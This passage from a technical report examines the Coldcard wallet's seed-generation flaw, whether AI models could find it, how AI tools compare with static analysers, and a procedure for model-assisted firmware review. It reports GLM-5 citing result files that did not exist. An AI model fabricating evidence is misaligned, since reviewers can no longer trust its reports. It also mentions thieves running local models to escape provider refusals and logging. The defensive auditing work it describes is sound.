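The table lists Kimi K3 as both a success and a failure. These results are consistent because "we gave the code to Kimi K3" can describe very different tests.

Proto and Bitkey conclude that the Opus team failed because of the repository set-up, not the model's reasoning. That is probably right, but the newsletter mentions no second run on a complete copy of the repository to confirm it. DeLorme's success with Opus 5 supports the same conclusion, although he already knew there was a bug to find, and Protos does not say whether he also fetched the submodules.

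A case outside bitcoin also supports the emphasis on coverage. PentesterLab (2026) describes Eddie Zhang's tests of whether tools could find an unpublished vulnerability in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. Semgrep, a conventional analyser, missed it, as did an autonomous agent that ran for almost 12 hours and used 60 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Leading models found it inconsistently. A local model found it every time, using 120 million tokens and a simple harness that went through the repository file by file. Almost every model recognised the flaw once it reached the right file. Coldcard's defect is harder to find this way because no single file reveals it. A harness that showed a model each file in turn would cover all the code but might still never show the setting together with the code it controls.

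Missing files are a less convincing explanation for Coinkite's own misses, because the company builds the firmware and so must have every submodule. It may, however, have given the models only part of the code. Coinkite advises other teams to test AI review at build and submodule boundaries, which suggests that it also sees the weakness there.

Results also depend on where the model is told to look. Hamilton pointed his models at the random-number code, while Coinkite may have asked for a general security review of a large codebase. The Reddit user's prompt was general, but the user knew the answer, which can affect a test even if the prompt doesn't reveal it. Someone who knows the answer may stop the run when the right item appears, try again when it doesn't, or count a vague warning about random numbers as a discovery, even though a person reading a long list of findings before the thefts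 might have skipped that warning.

The results also depend on which version of the code the models were given. Coinkite's statement does not rule out that it gave them the repaired firmware in August, in which case they were right to report nothing. The models that found the bug may have had help. WuBlockchain points out that the Reddit user's copy may have contained the fix or other clues, and a newly added check on `rng_get()` would make the bug's location fairly obvious. A model with web access could also have read Block's analysis. A model released before the thefts, such as Kimi K3, could not have learned the answer in training.

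The model named in a report may not be the one that answered. Hamilton asked for Fable and got Opus, because Anthropic's service redirected his requests. Coinkite reports that Claude Fable missed the bug but doesn't say whether its requests were also redirected. Results also vary by chance, so three misses in what may have been single runs are weak evidence about detection rates. People are also more likely to post that a model found a famous bug than that it didn't.

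The successes make it likely that mid-2026 models could trace this defect when they had the files and a reason to look at random numbers. There is much less evidence that they could find it without being told where to look. None of these tests combined a complete copy of the old code with a neutral prompt, no web access and a stated number of runs.

### Whether the thief used AI

On the day the thefts became public, Coinkite wrote that "we have to assume" someone had used AI to review older firmware and stumbled on the flaw. Protos presented this assumption as a deduction that someone had likely done so. By November, Coinkite's wording was more careful. BTC-ECHO reports that the company's postmortem calls AI-assisted discovery a plausible hypothesis, not an attribution. CoinLab adds that the postmortem offers no evidence of AI use and does not say who the thieves were.

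The hypothesis rests mainly on timing. Kimi K3's weights came out on Monday 27 July, and the first thefts followed on Wednesday night. Hamilton did not think this was a coincidence, though he said he had no proof. Thieves running the model on their own computers could have searched for vulnerabilities without a provider refusing or recording their requests.

The two-day gap between the theft and a model release is suggestive but weak evidence. If a notable model came out every two weeks, a theft on a random date would have a one-in-seven chance of falling within two days of a release. The thief could also have found the bug long before the theft, because it had been in public code since 2021.

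Two days is also a short time to understand the generator, reproduce its output, derive addresses from the candidate seeds, compare them with the blockchain and prepare the transfers. At a million candidates a second, one computer would need about three weeks to try all 1.8 trillion timer combinations for a single older device, even if the thief knew its chip identifier. Many computers, or a better understanding of the timers, could reduce that to hours. The thief could therefore have done the work in two days, but an earlier start would fit the facts at least as well.

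If Kimi K3 missed the bug in Coinkite's own tests, that counts against the theory that the model's release explains the theft. The theory could still be true, because a thief can run a model as many times as necessary, on many products, and needs only one success. But it would be stronger if the model found the bug easily.

The theory can apply only to the first attacker. WuBlockchain reports that Galaxy Research analysts thought the same operator might be behind the first two waves, but that the third differed enough that another attacker may have been involved. Anyone who began attacking after 30 July could have learned about the flaw from Block's analysis.

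Fortune reported on 3 August that investigators had not linked the thefts to any specific actor. WuBlockchain lists evidence that might support an attribution to AI, such as the attacker's tools, prompts or records of model use, and says that none of it is public. A controlled test in which Kimi K3 repeatedly found the bug in the June code without hints would make the theory more credible, but it wouldn't show that the thief had used Kimi K3.

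Luke Dashjr, a veteran bitcoin developer, objected that people could find faults in this code. The nine points he listed are evidence that a person could find this defect only if they include it. But his objection doesn't depend on the list, because tracing the call takes ordinary skill with C and patience with build settings. A thief who knows that a single flaw in the random numbers may be worth millions can spend months on them alone, while an auditor has many other parts of a wallet to check.

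## What reading code can and cannot establish

Some defects are visible to anyone who reads the right function, but others don't appear in the source code at all. The table sorts defects by the information a reviewer needs to find them.

| Information needed | Embedded example | What settles the question |
|---|---|---|
| One function | Buffer overflow in a packet handler | The function itself |
| Several files | Ignored error code from a hardware RNG | The calling code and the driver |
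| Build configuration and linker output | Misrouted call, as in the Coldcard | The settings and the linker's map file |
| Running hardware | Peripheral whose clock is off | A measurement on the device |

### From one function to the running device

This function stores a name that arrives in a radio packet.

```c
void set_name(const uint8_t *packet) {
    char name[16];
    memcpy(name, packet + 1, packet[0]);   /* first byte gives the length */
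    save_name(name);
}
```

The sender controls the first byte, so the function may copy up to 255 bytes into a 16-byte buffer. A reader can see the danger from this file alone, but the copy would be harmless if the caller had already limited the length.

A reviewer has to read more than one file to judge an ignored error code. The next example is adapted from *You're Doing IoT RNG*, a study by the security firm Bishop Fox of random numbers in small connected devices.

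```c
uint32_t r;
hal_get_random_number(&r);   /* discards the returned status */
add_to_key(r);
```

The call fails if the circuit has no fresh randomness ready. This is a real risk during key generation, because a 2,048-bit key needs at least 64 calls of 32 bits each in quick succession. After a failure, `r` may contain partly random bits, a zero or whatever was in that memory before. A reviewer has to read the driver, and perhaps the chip's manual, to find out which of these it contains.

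Bishop Fox looked at public code that calls two such functions and found that almost nobody checked the status. The mistake is clearly common, though Bishop Fox goes well beyond this evidence when it claims that basically every connected device with a hardware RNG is vulnerable. The mistake is also easy to make, as Bishop Fox's own researchers followed the STM32 documentation carefully and still mishandled the errors at first.

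A call can go to the wrong function even when the code of both the caller and that function is correct. A reviewer can spot this bug only by knowing which function the build used, and the linker's map file shows that.

Reading source code cannot settle some questions about whether the hardware is working. Microcontrollers save power by switching off the clock signal to peripherals, the circuits that handle jobs such as timing and communication. On many chips, a peripheral without a clock ignores commands and returns zeros. A careful reader can notice if the line of code that switches the clock on is missing, but can't tell from the source if the oscillator on the board fails to start. Block ran into the same kind of limit with the Coldcard's timers.

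Other facts about hardware are written down, but not in the code. Bishop Fox got very poor random numbers from the LPC 54628 chip and eventually found the reason on page 1,106 of its manual. After using one number, the program has to discard the next 32. A driver without that step looks complete to anyone who hasn't read the manual. Measurements can also mislead. Bishop Fox reported a repeating pattern in a Nordic chip's output and later traced it to a bug in its own test code.

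### What conventional tools make of the misrouted call

The simplest analysers match patterns, such as a call to a function with a certain name. Semgrep works mainly in this way. A rule against the C library's `rand()` would catch a fault that Bishop Fox describes in Contiki-NG, an operating system for small devices. On one Nordic chip, Contiki-NG seeds `rand()` with 16 bits from the hardware RNG, which leaves at most 65,536 possible sequences. Someone who checked only that the firmware reads the hardware RNG would miss this fault. The same rule would not match the Coldcard's generator, which is called Yasmarang, and few people who write rules are likely to have heard of it.

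Data-flow tools follow values through a program and report any path from a source, where untrusted data enters, to a sink, where that data could do damage. Their rules specify the sources and sinks. In `set_name()`, the source is the packet and the sink is the length given to `memcpy()`. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, turns the code into a database and queries it for such paths.

In the Coldcard, the wallet seed doesn't depend on data from an outsider, so an ordinary data-flow query finds no source. The path also starts in Python and ends in C. Data-flow tools usually analyse one language at a time, so someone would have to specify which C function implements `ngu.random.bytes()`.

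Compiler warnings can catch some of these problems. Marking a driver function with GCC's `warn_unused_result` attribute makes the compiler warn about callers that discard its status, which would expose the ignored error code. For build settings, `-Wundef` warns when the preprocessor evaluates an undefined name in an `#if`, according to GNU's documentation.

`#ifdef` and `#ifndef` never trigger it, because "no such name" is a perfectly normal answer to the question they ask.

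```c
#if ENABLE_RGN        /* misspelt: -Wundef warns */
#ifdef ENABLE_RGN     /* misspelt: no warning */
#ifndef ENABLE_RNG    /* spelt correctly, defined as 0: no warning */
```

The last line shows the situation in the Coldcard. Writing the test as `#if !defined ENABLE_RNG` wouldn't help, because `#if defined` and `#ifdef` are equivalent according to GCC's manual.

A programmer's blog note, *#ifdef and -Wundef* (2008), therefore recommended moving away from `#ifdef` so that the warning could take effect. The GNU project's C library, glibc, has a stricter policy. According to its *The Great -Wundef purge*, every macro that controls such a choice must always have a value, and code must test it with `#if`. Under that policy, the guard in the Coldcard's library would have tested the macro's value and stopped the build, although `-Wundef` would have given no warning.

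The glibc project points out a weakness in the policy. Many projects have a header that sets a macro to 0 if nobody has defined it. The macro then always has a value, so the `-Wundef` warning never appears, even if a developer misspelt its name when trying to switch it on.

### A rule that would catch it

None of these tools has a built-in rule that wallet seeds must come from hardware, so none reports a violation. Requiring hardware for all random numbers would be a bad general rule, since a PRNG is the right choice for a game or a simulation. The requirement is specific to the product, so someone who knows the product has to write it down.

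A data-flow rule could mark the output of known PRNGs as unsafe and report any that reaches a wallet seed. This works only if the rule's author knows the PRNG is there, and the developer quoted in Coinkite's technical account did not know this one was in the source code. A stricter rule would accept only bytes from the board's hardware driver and report everything else, including output from generators the rule's author doesn't know about.

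Checking the compiled files is simpler. The script below uses `nm`, a standard tool that lists the symbols in an object file. The file names are invented.

```sh
# the board's own driver must supply rng_get()
nm -g --defined-only board_rng.o | grep -q ' T rng_get$' || exit 1
# the platform's fallback file must supply nothing
test -z "$(nm -g --defined-only fallback_rng.o)" || exit 1
```

Coinkite added roughly this to its repaired build, but it protects only one name, so if a developer later moved the wallet code to a different random function, both checks would still pass. The strict data-flow rule would report the change.

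In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of product knowledge helps. They ran CodeQL on 50 known memory leaks in C and C++ projects. It found three with its standard rules and 28 after they specified which functions in each project allocate and release memory. CodeQL could therefore follow the code paths behind many of the leaks it had first missed, but had lacked the information to recognise them.

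### What a model adds

A model may be able to infer the requirement, because programmers leave signs of their intentions in names and comments. In the Coldcard's cryptography library, the random source is named `CHIP_TRNG_32()`, and the guard's error message is a request for a hardware generator. The comment beside the Coldcard's setting refers to the maker's own version. In Infineon's copy of the MicroPython file, a comment describes the formula as "not really ideal" even for chips without an RNG, and the Coldcard's chip has one. A reader who follows the call and takes these remarks seriously can see, without any rule about seeds, that the result contradicts what the programmers intended.

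This ability is most useful when the defect is something missing. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) tests models on web applications that return a record without checking whether the user is allowed to see it. A pattern rule has no dangerous function to flag in that code. Misrouted calls pose much the same problem, since every line looks acceptable.

Semgrep scored each set-up by F1, which combines precision P, the share of reports that are correct, with recall R, the share of known flaws found:

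F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A low value of either one pulls the score down sharply.

| Model | In Semgrep's pipeline | With a prompt or a general coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53% | 28% (reported jointly with Opus 4.7) |
| GLM-5.2 | Not tested | 39% |

Semgrep's pipeline lists the application's endpoints, the addresses at which it accepts requests, and directs the model to them. In the other set-ups, the model had the same prompt, with some advice on what to look for, but had to search the code without a list. GPT-5.5 scored three times as high with the list. For firmware, a comparable list would contain every place in the code that creates a key or a password, and the model would trace each key or password to its source of randomness.

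The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. Semgrep sells the pipeline, and it ran the comparison once, on one type of flaw. It gives Claude Code's score as 32% in the text, but as 28% and 37% in its results for different versions of Opus. It also didn't test conventional rules on their own, so the comparison is between ways of using models.

### Models compared with analysers

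Early research on language models mostly studied an easier problem. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) covers 227 studies published between January 2020 and June 2025. The most common task was classification, in which a model labels a piece of code as vulnerable or not. PrimeVul, an influential dataset from 2024, had more accurate labels than its predecessors and no exact duplicates, but it still consisted of separate functions. That format cannot represent the misrouted call, because each function is correct on its own.

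Agents have changed this because they can open more files as needed. In *DREA* (2026), an agent system for whole repositories, one model identifies a possible flaw and then directs the search for code that would support or refute it. This directed search was the main reason *DREA* did better than methods that give a model a fixed selection of code.

Li and colleagues provide the most useful comparison with conventional tools. They collected 265 known flaws from real projects, 110 of them in C or C++, and ran two general coding agents, five specialised model-based tools and four conventional analysers. The C and C++ flaws were memory leaks, uses of memory after its release and uses of null pointers. These are the combined results for the agents and the conventional analysers:

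| Tool | Flaws found, of 110 | Recall | Reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 66 | 60% | 163 | 40% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 65 | 59% | 244 | 27% |
| CodeQL | 15 | 14% | 1,131 | 1% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 | 0% | 23 | 0% |
| Semgrep | 0 | 0% | 2 | 0% |

Codex found 64% of the 155 Java flaws and Claude Code found 82%, while no conventional analyser found more than 15% of the flaws it was tested on. Most of the specialised tools did poorly. RepoAudit, for example, found only two of the C and C++ flaws even with GPT-5.4, while Codex found 66 with the same model. Li and colleagues attribute this to rigid workflows that prevent the model from exploring.

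The precision figures are probably somewhat too low, because the researchers counted a report on a known vulnerable file as false if it didn't match a known flaw, and a few of those reports may have described real flaws. The recall figures may be too high, because the flaws came from existing public collections and the models may have seen some of the fixes in training. They may also be too low for current models, because stronger ones have appeared since the study.

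Li and colleagues also ran the tools on current software, which had no list of known flaws. On nine C and C++ projects or modules, 9% of Codex's 22 reports were false, as were 74% of Claude Code's 54. CodeQL made 6,345 reports on a single project, the multimedia software gpac. Most flagged missing null-pointer checks, but 4,827 concerned functions that never return null under that project's conventions. Again, a standard rule does not include such conventions, but a model might infer them from the surrounding code.

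Codex's 9% figure warrants some caution because the researchers used Codex to decide which reports, including its own, were false. People checked 621 of these decisions across all the tools and agreed with 94% of them.

An earlier comparison provides similar evidence. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) tested both kinds of tool on ten C# projects containing 63 flaws. GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 had F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.80, while SonarQube, CodeQL and Snyk Code scored between 0.26 and 0.55. The models scored higher mainly because they found more of the flaws. But the flaws included hard-coded passwords and outdated libraries, which a reader can spot in one place.

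There is therefore good evidence that models are better than standard rules at analyzing source code. It is much less clear how far this applies to a misrouted call, since none of the eight types of flaw that Li and colleagues studied comes from the way a program is built.

### Where a model's reading goes wrong

When a submodule is missing, as in the Opus team's run, a model may guess what a function does from its name. For example, it may assume that `ngu.random.bytes()` is a good source of random bytes. A careful reviewer, human or model, would report that the definition is missing and leave the question open.

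Having all the files may not be enough to tell which definition the linker will use. Many embedded platforms use weak definitions, which the linker ignores if another file in the build supplies an ordinary one.

```c
__attribute__((weak)) uint32_t rng_get(void) { return next_in_formula(); }
```

Someone who reads a line of firmware source can't tell whether the device runs it without knowing which other files the build includes. The repository may contain a better `rng_get()` for a different board, and a model that finds that version first may assume the device uses it. An agent with access to the build's output can check which version was compiled.

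Models also miss bugs when a safeguard looks right but doesn't work. Li and colleagues describe a memory leak in ImageMagick, an image-processing program, where a function allocates memory at line 2770 and may return early at line 2785. Claude Code classified the path as safe because the function releases the memory at line 2831, but the program never reaches that line after the early return. A model could easily make the same error with the Coldcard's guard.

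Agents can also miss bugs in large codebases simply because they overlook relevant code. In one Linux kernel memory leak, `nlmsg_new()` allocated the memory, in a file of more than 17,000 lines. Codex and Claude Code searched the file for functions that might allocate memory, but neither identified this one. Li and colleagues attribute 40 of Codex's 44 misses in C and C++, and 40 of Claude Code's 45, to relevant functions that the agent didn't recognise or calls that it didn't examine. The missed flaws also tended to be in larger files.

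Naming the relevant functions helped both the agents and CodeQL. With the names, Codex found 45 of the 50 memory leaks, up from 34, and Claude Code found 48, up from 40. Someone who knows a device can probably improve a model's review considerably just by listing the functions that handle the device's secrets.

*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents trace a flaw through a repository, using a dataset of 184 published flaws from 23 popular open-source projects. Each agent received the vulnerable code and the flaw's public description, so it knew what kind of flaw to look for. It had to identify where an attacker's request enters, where the damage occurs and the steps between them. The agents could search and print files but couldn't build or run anything, so the test covered only what they could find by reading code.

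The best agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the OpenHands harness, found seven of the 31 flaws with the longest paths, those of nine steps or more. The same model found only three in Claude Code's harness, though a difference of four flaws in such a small set may be partly due to chance. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, found 6% of the flaws with short paths, 3% of those with eight steps and none of the longest. These scores probably understate what the best models can do, because Ji and colleagues tested only open-weight models and accepted an answer only if it placed both ends of the path within five lines of the reference.

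The Coldcard's path from wallet creation to Yasmarang has about six steps, which would put it among the easier cases by length alone. It is harder because it crosses from Python into C and because its last step depends on a setting in a file outside the call path.

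## Setting up a model review of firmware

The procedure below assumes that a team is reviewing its own firmware and can build the program and see exactly which code went into it. The team repeatedly runs two searches, a directed one in which a model checks a few written rules and an open one for other bugs. Most of the evidence for this procedure comes from other software, mainly web applications and the Linux kernel.

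### 1. Fix the released source and build it

The team should review the version that customers have, not the current development version. The team checks out that release's tag with every submodule and builds it with the release settings.

```sh
git clone --recurse-submodules --branch v1.4.2 <repository>
git submodule status --recursive
```

In the second command's output, a minus sign marks a submodule that Git hasn't fetched, and a plus sign marks one whose version differs from the one recorded in the release. A product sold on several boards needs a build for each, because the settings may differ. If the same source always produces the same file, the team can also compare its build with the released firmware, excluding the signature. A mismatch means the review would cover a different program from the one released.

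A ready-made prompt can undo this work. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested 24 combinations of model and harness on a web gateway, and their shortest prompt tells the model to skip generated files and third-party code stored in the repository. Skipping that code is sensible for a web application with thousands of outside packages, but in the Coldcard it could have hidden both the faulty guard and the software generator.

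### 2. Add the build's output

The source shows what the firmware might contain, and the build's output shows what it does contain. Three files are especially useful.

```sh
# which lines the preprocessor kept
arm-none-eabi-gcc <release flags> -E rng.c > rng.i
# which file supplied each function, and which files use it
arm-none-eabi-gcc <release flags and objects> -Wl,-Map=firmware.map,--cref
# the finished machine code as readable instructions
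arm-none-eabi-objdump -d firmware.elf > firmware.lst
```

The agent still needs the original source code, because preprocessing removes the comments and macro names that reveal what the programmers intended. It should open the three outputs as needed rather than have them all pasted into the prompt. A preprocessed C file can run to tens of thousands of lines, most of them copied from headers, which would make the few relevant lines hard to find.

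An agent may ignore the tools and files it is given. Galea Curmi and Wilde offered several models a tool for looking up which functions call which. GPT-5.5 used it for every batch of files, but Gemma-4-31B, a small model, used it for only three of 32 batches. The team should therefore read the agent's log. If the agent never opened the linker map, any claim it makes about which function the firmware calls is a guess.

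### 3. Write the security properties as checkable statements

A property is checkable if someone could disprove it by pointing to a line of code or an instruction.

| Vague request | Checkable statement |
|---|---|
| Check the random numbers | Every byte of the seed comes from the hardware RNG |
| Check the error handling | No key-making code uses a random number after the driver has reported an error |
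| Check the encryption | No two messages under the same key share a nonce (a number meant for one use) |
| Check the debug port | The release build locks the debug port before it loads any secret |

The exact wording of a claim matters. On the later Coldcard models, four bytes from the secure elements reached the generator, so "the seed uses hardware randomness" would have been true, even though "every byte of the seed comes from hardware randomness" would have been false.

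Models often miss bugs that break unwritten rules. *GLM-5.2’s Code Reviews Are Only as Good as Your Prompt*, by the coding-agent company Kilo, describes a test with ten subtle bugs planted in a task-management program. GLM-5.2 found between four and seven per run. It reliably caught mistakes inside a single function, but kept missing three places where archived tasks still appeared in normal views. Nothing in the code specified that those views should exclude archived tasks. Kilo recommends including such rules in the prompt.

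The same applies to cryptography. *The History Is the Detector* compares five review set-ups on an old version of wolfSSL, and none reported a nonce-reuse flaw in the code. IBM's researchers, who built two of the set-ups, explain that their system has no rule describing this mistake because it spans a series of encryptions rather than one dangerous call.

A model can be very effective when it has a precise description of the fault. In *Claude Code Can Debug Low-level Cryptography*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda describes writing a new signature algorithm whose tests failed. Claude Code, running Opus 4.1, found the bug within minutes. Valsorda then restored two earlier bugs, one of which had taken him an hour or two to find by hand, and it found both. All three were directed searches, with a failing test to prove that something was wrong. A team checking a property usually has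 no failing test, so the agent can answer that all is well. The next step makes it harder for the agent to give that answer without evidence.

### 4. Ask for the whole path, with evidence for each link

The agent should trace the sensitive operation all the way to the hardware register, the address where the program reads the circuit's output. Here is a sample instruction for the seed.

```text
Property: every byte of the seed comes from the hardware RNG.

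The review starts at make_new_wallet() and follows the random bytes one call at a time until it reaches a read of the RNG's data register or the path ends somewhere else.

For each link, give the file and line, and the evidence:
- the preprocessed file, where the code depends on a setting
- firmware.map, where another file supplies the function
- the disassembly, for the final function

The reviewer should not infer what a function does from its name, a comment or an error message. The reviewer should also list anything else that is mixed into the seed.

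End with HOLDS, FAILS or NOT ESTABLISHED. If a file is missing,
answer NOT ESTABLISHED and name the file.
```

A good answer for the affected Coldcard firmware would look like this. The layout is invented, but the path is the one Block traced.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| `make_new_wallet()` takes 32 bytes from `random.bytes()` | Coldcard's Python source |
| That name leads to `ngu.random.bytes()` | `shared/random.py` |
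| libngu fills the bytes by calling `rng_get()` | libngu's preprocessed `random.c` |
| MicroPython's `rng.c` supplies `rng_get()` | Linker map |
| This version calls `pyb_rng_yasmarang()` | MicroPython's preprocessed `rng.c` |
| Yasmarang starts from the chip's identifier and timers, and never reads the RNG's data register | Source and disassembly |

The verdict is FAILS. A complete answer would also list the second generator that libngu mixes in.

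A bad answer might be: "The seed comes from libngu's hardware generator. libngu refuses to build without one, and the board's driver is in the firmware. HOLDS." The first sentence relies on the name `CHIP_TRNG_32()`. The second relies on the error message in a guard that didn't work, and on a driver that the seed code never calls. The answer doesn't name the file that supplied `rng_get()`.

Another bad answer would give the correct verdict without the path, for example by warning that the random numbers "may be weak". An engineer could reasonably dismiss that as boilerplate.

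Models can also invent evidence. The security researcher Karsten Nohl reports in *Beyond Fable* that GLM-5 cited result files that didn't exist on disk, attributing them to two analysis tools. Checking that a cited line exists takes seconds, much less time than confirming a finding, so the team should do it for every link, including those in answers that end in HOLDS.

### 5. Search for what nobody thought to write down

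The list of properties covers only the dangers that the team foresaw, so it also needs an open search. Anthropic's set-up for Claude Mythos Preview is a useful starting point because it is so simple. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe these stages:

- They put the program and its source code in a container with no internet access.
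- The model rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug.
- A separate Claude Code agent starts on each file, beginning with the highest ratings. Its prompt is a paragraph that amounts to a request to find a vulnerability.
- The agent reads the code, forms a suspicion and runs the program to test it, adding debugging code if necessary. It ends with either a bug report and a working demonstration or a statement that it found nothing.
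- A final agent receives each report and judges whether the bug is real and important.

A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video library, cost about $10,000. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

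Firmware needs some changes to this design, starting with the ratings. Carlini and colleagues say a file that only defines constants might be rated 1, but the setting that caused the Coldcard's flaw was in a file much like that. The team should attach each settings file to the code it controls, so that an agent reads them together.

Firmware can also be harder to run than other programs, since it may need an emulator or a real board. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because AddressSanitizer detects them reliably while the program runs. But a predictable random seed doesn't cause a crash, so an agent that can only look for crashes would miss it.

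The third change is to search by component boundary as well as by file, which follows Coinkite's advice to test AI review at those boundaries. The `--cref` option in step 2 adds a table to the linker map that lists each function with the file that defines it and the files that use it, and a script can group these entries by component. Ten components give at most 45 pairs to review, and many pairs share no functions. Each agent then receives one pair with its settings and two questions: what does the calling code assume about the function, and does the version in this build satisfy that assumption?

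Some inconsistencies appear only when the agent compares all the callers. In Kilo's test, GPT-5.5 made a table of which parts of the program filtered out archived and deleted tasks, a comparison that GLM-5.2 had skipped. A similar table of everything in the Coldcard that used random numbers would have shown five places calling the hardware driver and two calling libngu. That difference doesn't prove a defect, but it is a reason to check why the callers differ.

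Narrow assignments help only if together they cover the firmware. The security firm AISLE tested how well cheap models reasoned about some of Mythos's bugs, but *Are Mythos Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* points out that the results didn't show that such a model would find the same bugs if given a large codebase and a general request.

Finding a few real bugs can also make a team overconfident. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, warn that a general coding agent finds the bugs in the code it happens to read, and that its user can't tell what it skipped. The harness should therefore record which files and boundaries each agent examined. If most reports concern the same few files, the search was probably too narrow.

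The final agent may also reject genuine flaws, so the team should check its work. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's tests, each model discarded about a tenth of the genuine flaws it had found when it rechecked its own findings. The team should keep the rejected reports, at least for code that handles secrets.

### 6. Repeat the runs and vary the models

If each run has a probability p of reporting a certain flaw, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one hit in n runs is

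1 − (1 − p)^n

To reach a chance c, the team needs at least this many runs:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, by the security researcher Sean Heelan, gives realistic values of p. In 2025, Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model some code from ksmbd, a file server in the Linux kernel, containing a flaw that Heelan had already found by hand. The model had no tools. The prompt described the server and asked for use-after-free flaws, in which a program uses memory it has already released, so the search was partly directed.

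o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs when given about 3,300 lines of code, covering one command and the functions behind it. It reported no bug in 66 runs and made 28 false reports. When given about 12,000 lines, covering all the commands, it found the flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but it also found a similar flaw that Heelan hadn't known about.

| Detection rate per run | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for a 95% chance |
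|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 8% | 9 | 36 |
| 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 |

Giving the model less code at a time can therefore save many runs, but only if the slice contains everything needed to see the flaw. The 299 figure is very uncertain, because one success in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. At the average cost of Anthropic's OpenBSD runs, 36 runs would cost less than $720 and 299 runs less than $6,000.

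The team shouldn't keep only the findings on which most runs agree, because a flaw with a detection rate of 8% would almost never be among them. Keeping everything means reading more false reports. At the rates in Heelan's smaller test, 36 runs would produce about three correct reports and ten false ones. For the larger test, Heelan put the ratio at roughly one useful report to 50 others.

#### Why the formula is too optimistic

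The formula works for a single flaw with a known detection rate. A team looking for unknown flaws has at best an average rate, and that average can include flaws the model never finds. Suppose the average is 8% because half the flaws have a rate of 16% and the other half have a rate of zero. After 36 runs, the team would have found about 50% of the flaws, not the 95% that the formula gives for a rate of 8%. Runs often miss a flaw for the same reason, such as an absent file, a misleading comment or a gap in the model's knowledge, and repeating the run with the same set-up doesn't fix that.

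*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) found that repeated runs covered far fewer flaws than independent runs would have. Its agents tried to reproduce 100 known Linux kernel flaws and succeeded with 56 in the first run and 52 in the second. Together, the two runs covered 63 flaws, while independent runs at those rates would have covered about 79. A third attempt at the remaining flaws raised the total to 64, compared with about 90 expected from three independent runs. Further attempts added none.

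In *The History Is the Detector*, the total number of findings levelled off more slowly over ten scans of the Pillow image library. Together the scans reported 243 suspicious places in the code, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. On average, three scans covered 76% of the total and five covered 86%. But repeating the scan could not have found 16 of the 21 flaws that Pillow's developers later fixed in that old version, because the scanner's earlier stages hadn't selected the code for the model to review.

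The scanner gave the model suspicious places in the code in small batches. When the verdict on one place changed between scans, the verdicts on others in its batch tended to change too. A team that repeats a review should therefore also change how it divides the code. If repeated runs stop producing new findings, changing the division, prompt or model is likely to help more than another repetition.

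#### Choosing several models

The choice of model can greatly affect the chance of finding a particular flaw. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes testing GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the same harness on bugs that Mythos had found. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Opus found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. If the two models had the same detection rate, the chance of a split that extreme would be at most 1 in 32.

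Galea Curmi and Wilde found the same pattern on a larger scale. Their 24 combinations, run twice each, together found 265 confirmed flaws. The best combination found 160 of them in its two runs, and 38 were found by only one combination. The flaws weren't public at the time of the tests, so the models can't have learned about them from published reports.

Consistency is a poor reason to choose a model. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Gemini gave nearly the same results each time, while Claude varied more but had a 15% higher detection rate.

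For narrow questions, several runs of a cheap model may be better value than one run of an expensive one. A Pillow scan with gpt-5-mini cost about $161 and reported 134 suspicious places, while one with GPT-5.5 cost about $900 and reported 127. Ten scans with the small model covered at least 97% of what GPT-5.5 reported. These reports are unconfirmed, though, and the scanner had already selected each place to examine. Tracing a seed through three repositories is harder, so the strongest available model makes sense for step 4.

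A company that can't send its source code to an outside service can still have a cloud model write the review instructions and a local model read the code. Nohl did this with a small model on a laptop, and each review took less than 90 minutes. The cloud model worked from file names and other descriptions of the project, so this setup still requires sharing those with the outside service.

The team should also record which model answered each request. If the provider redirects some requests to another model, as happened to Hamilton, a review that seems to use three models may be using only two.

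### How much the prompt and the harness matter

Galea Curmi and Wilde compared a short prompt with a detailed one that describes severity levels, types of vulnerability and common false alarms. They also tested the detailed prompt with a call graph, a map of which functions call which. The table shows the average number of confirmed flaws per run, with the cost of the run in brackets.

| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt with call graph |
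|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 ($100) | 86.5 ($108) | 80.0 ($107) |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 ($6) | 91.5 ($20) | 87.0 ($5) |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 ($13) | 71.5 ($71) | 42.0 ($24) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 ($0.12) | 21.0 ($0.22) | 25.5 ($0.25) |

The detailed prompt helped every model and more than doubled GLM-5.1's result. Adding the call graph helped only Gemma. Each figure comes from two runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. In a separate test on 21 known flaws in C and C++ code, the call graph helped each of the four models find one or two more.

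These results are a reason to be selective in step 2, but not to leave out the linker map. A call graph mostly repeats what a strong model can work out from the source, while the map may add information that the source doesn't contain.

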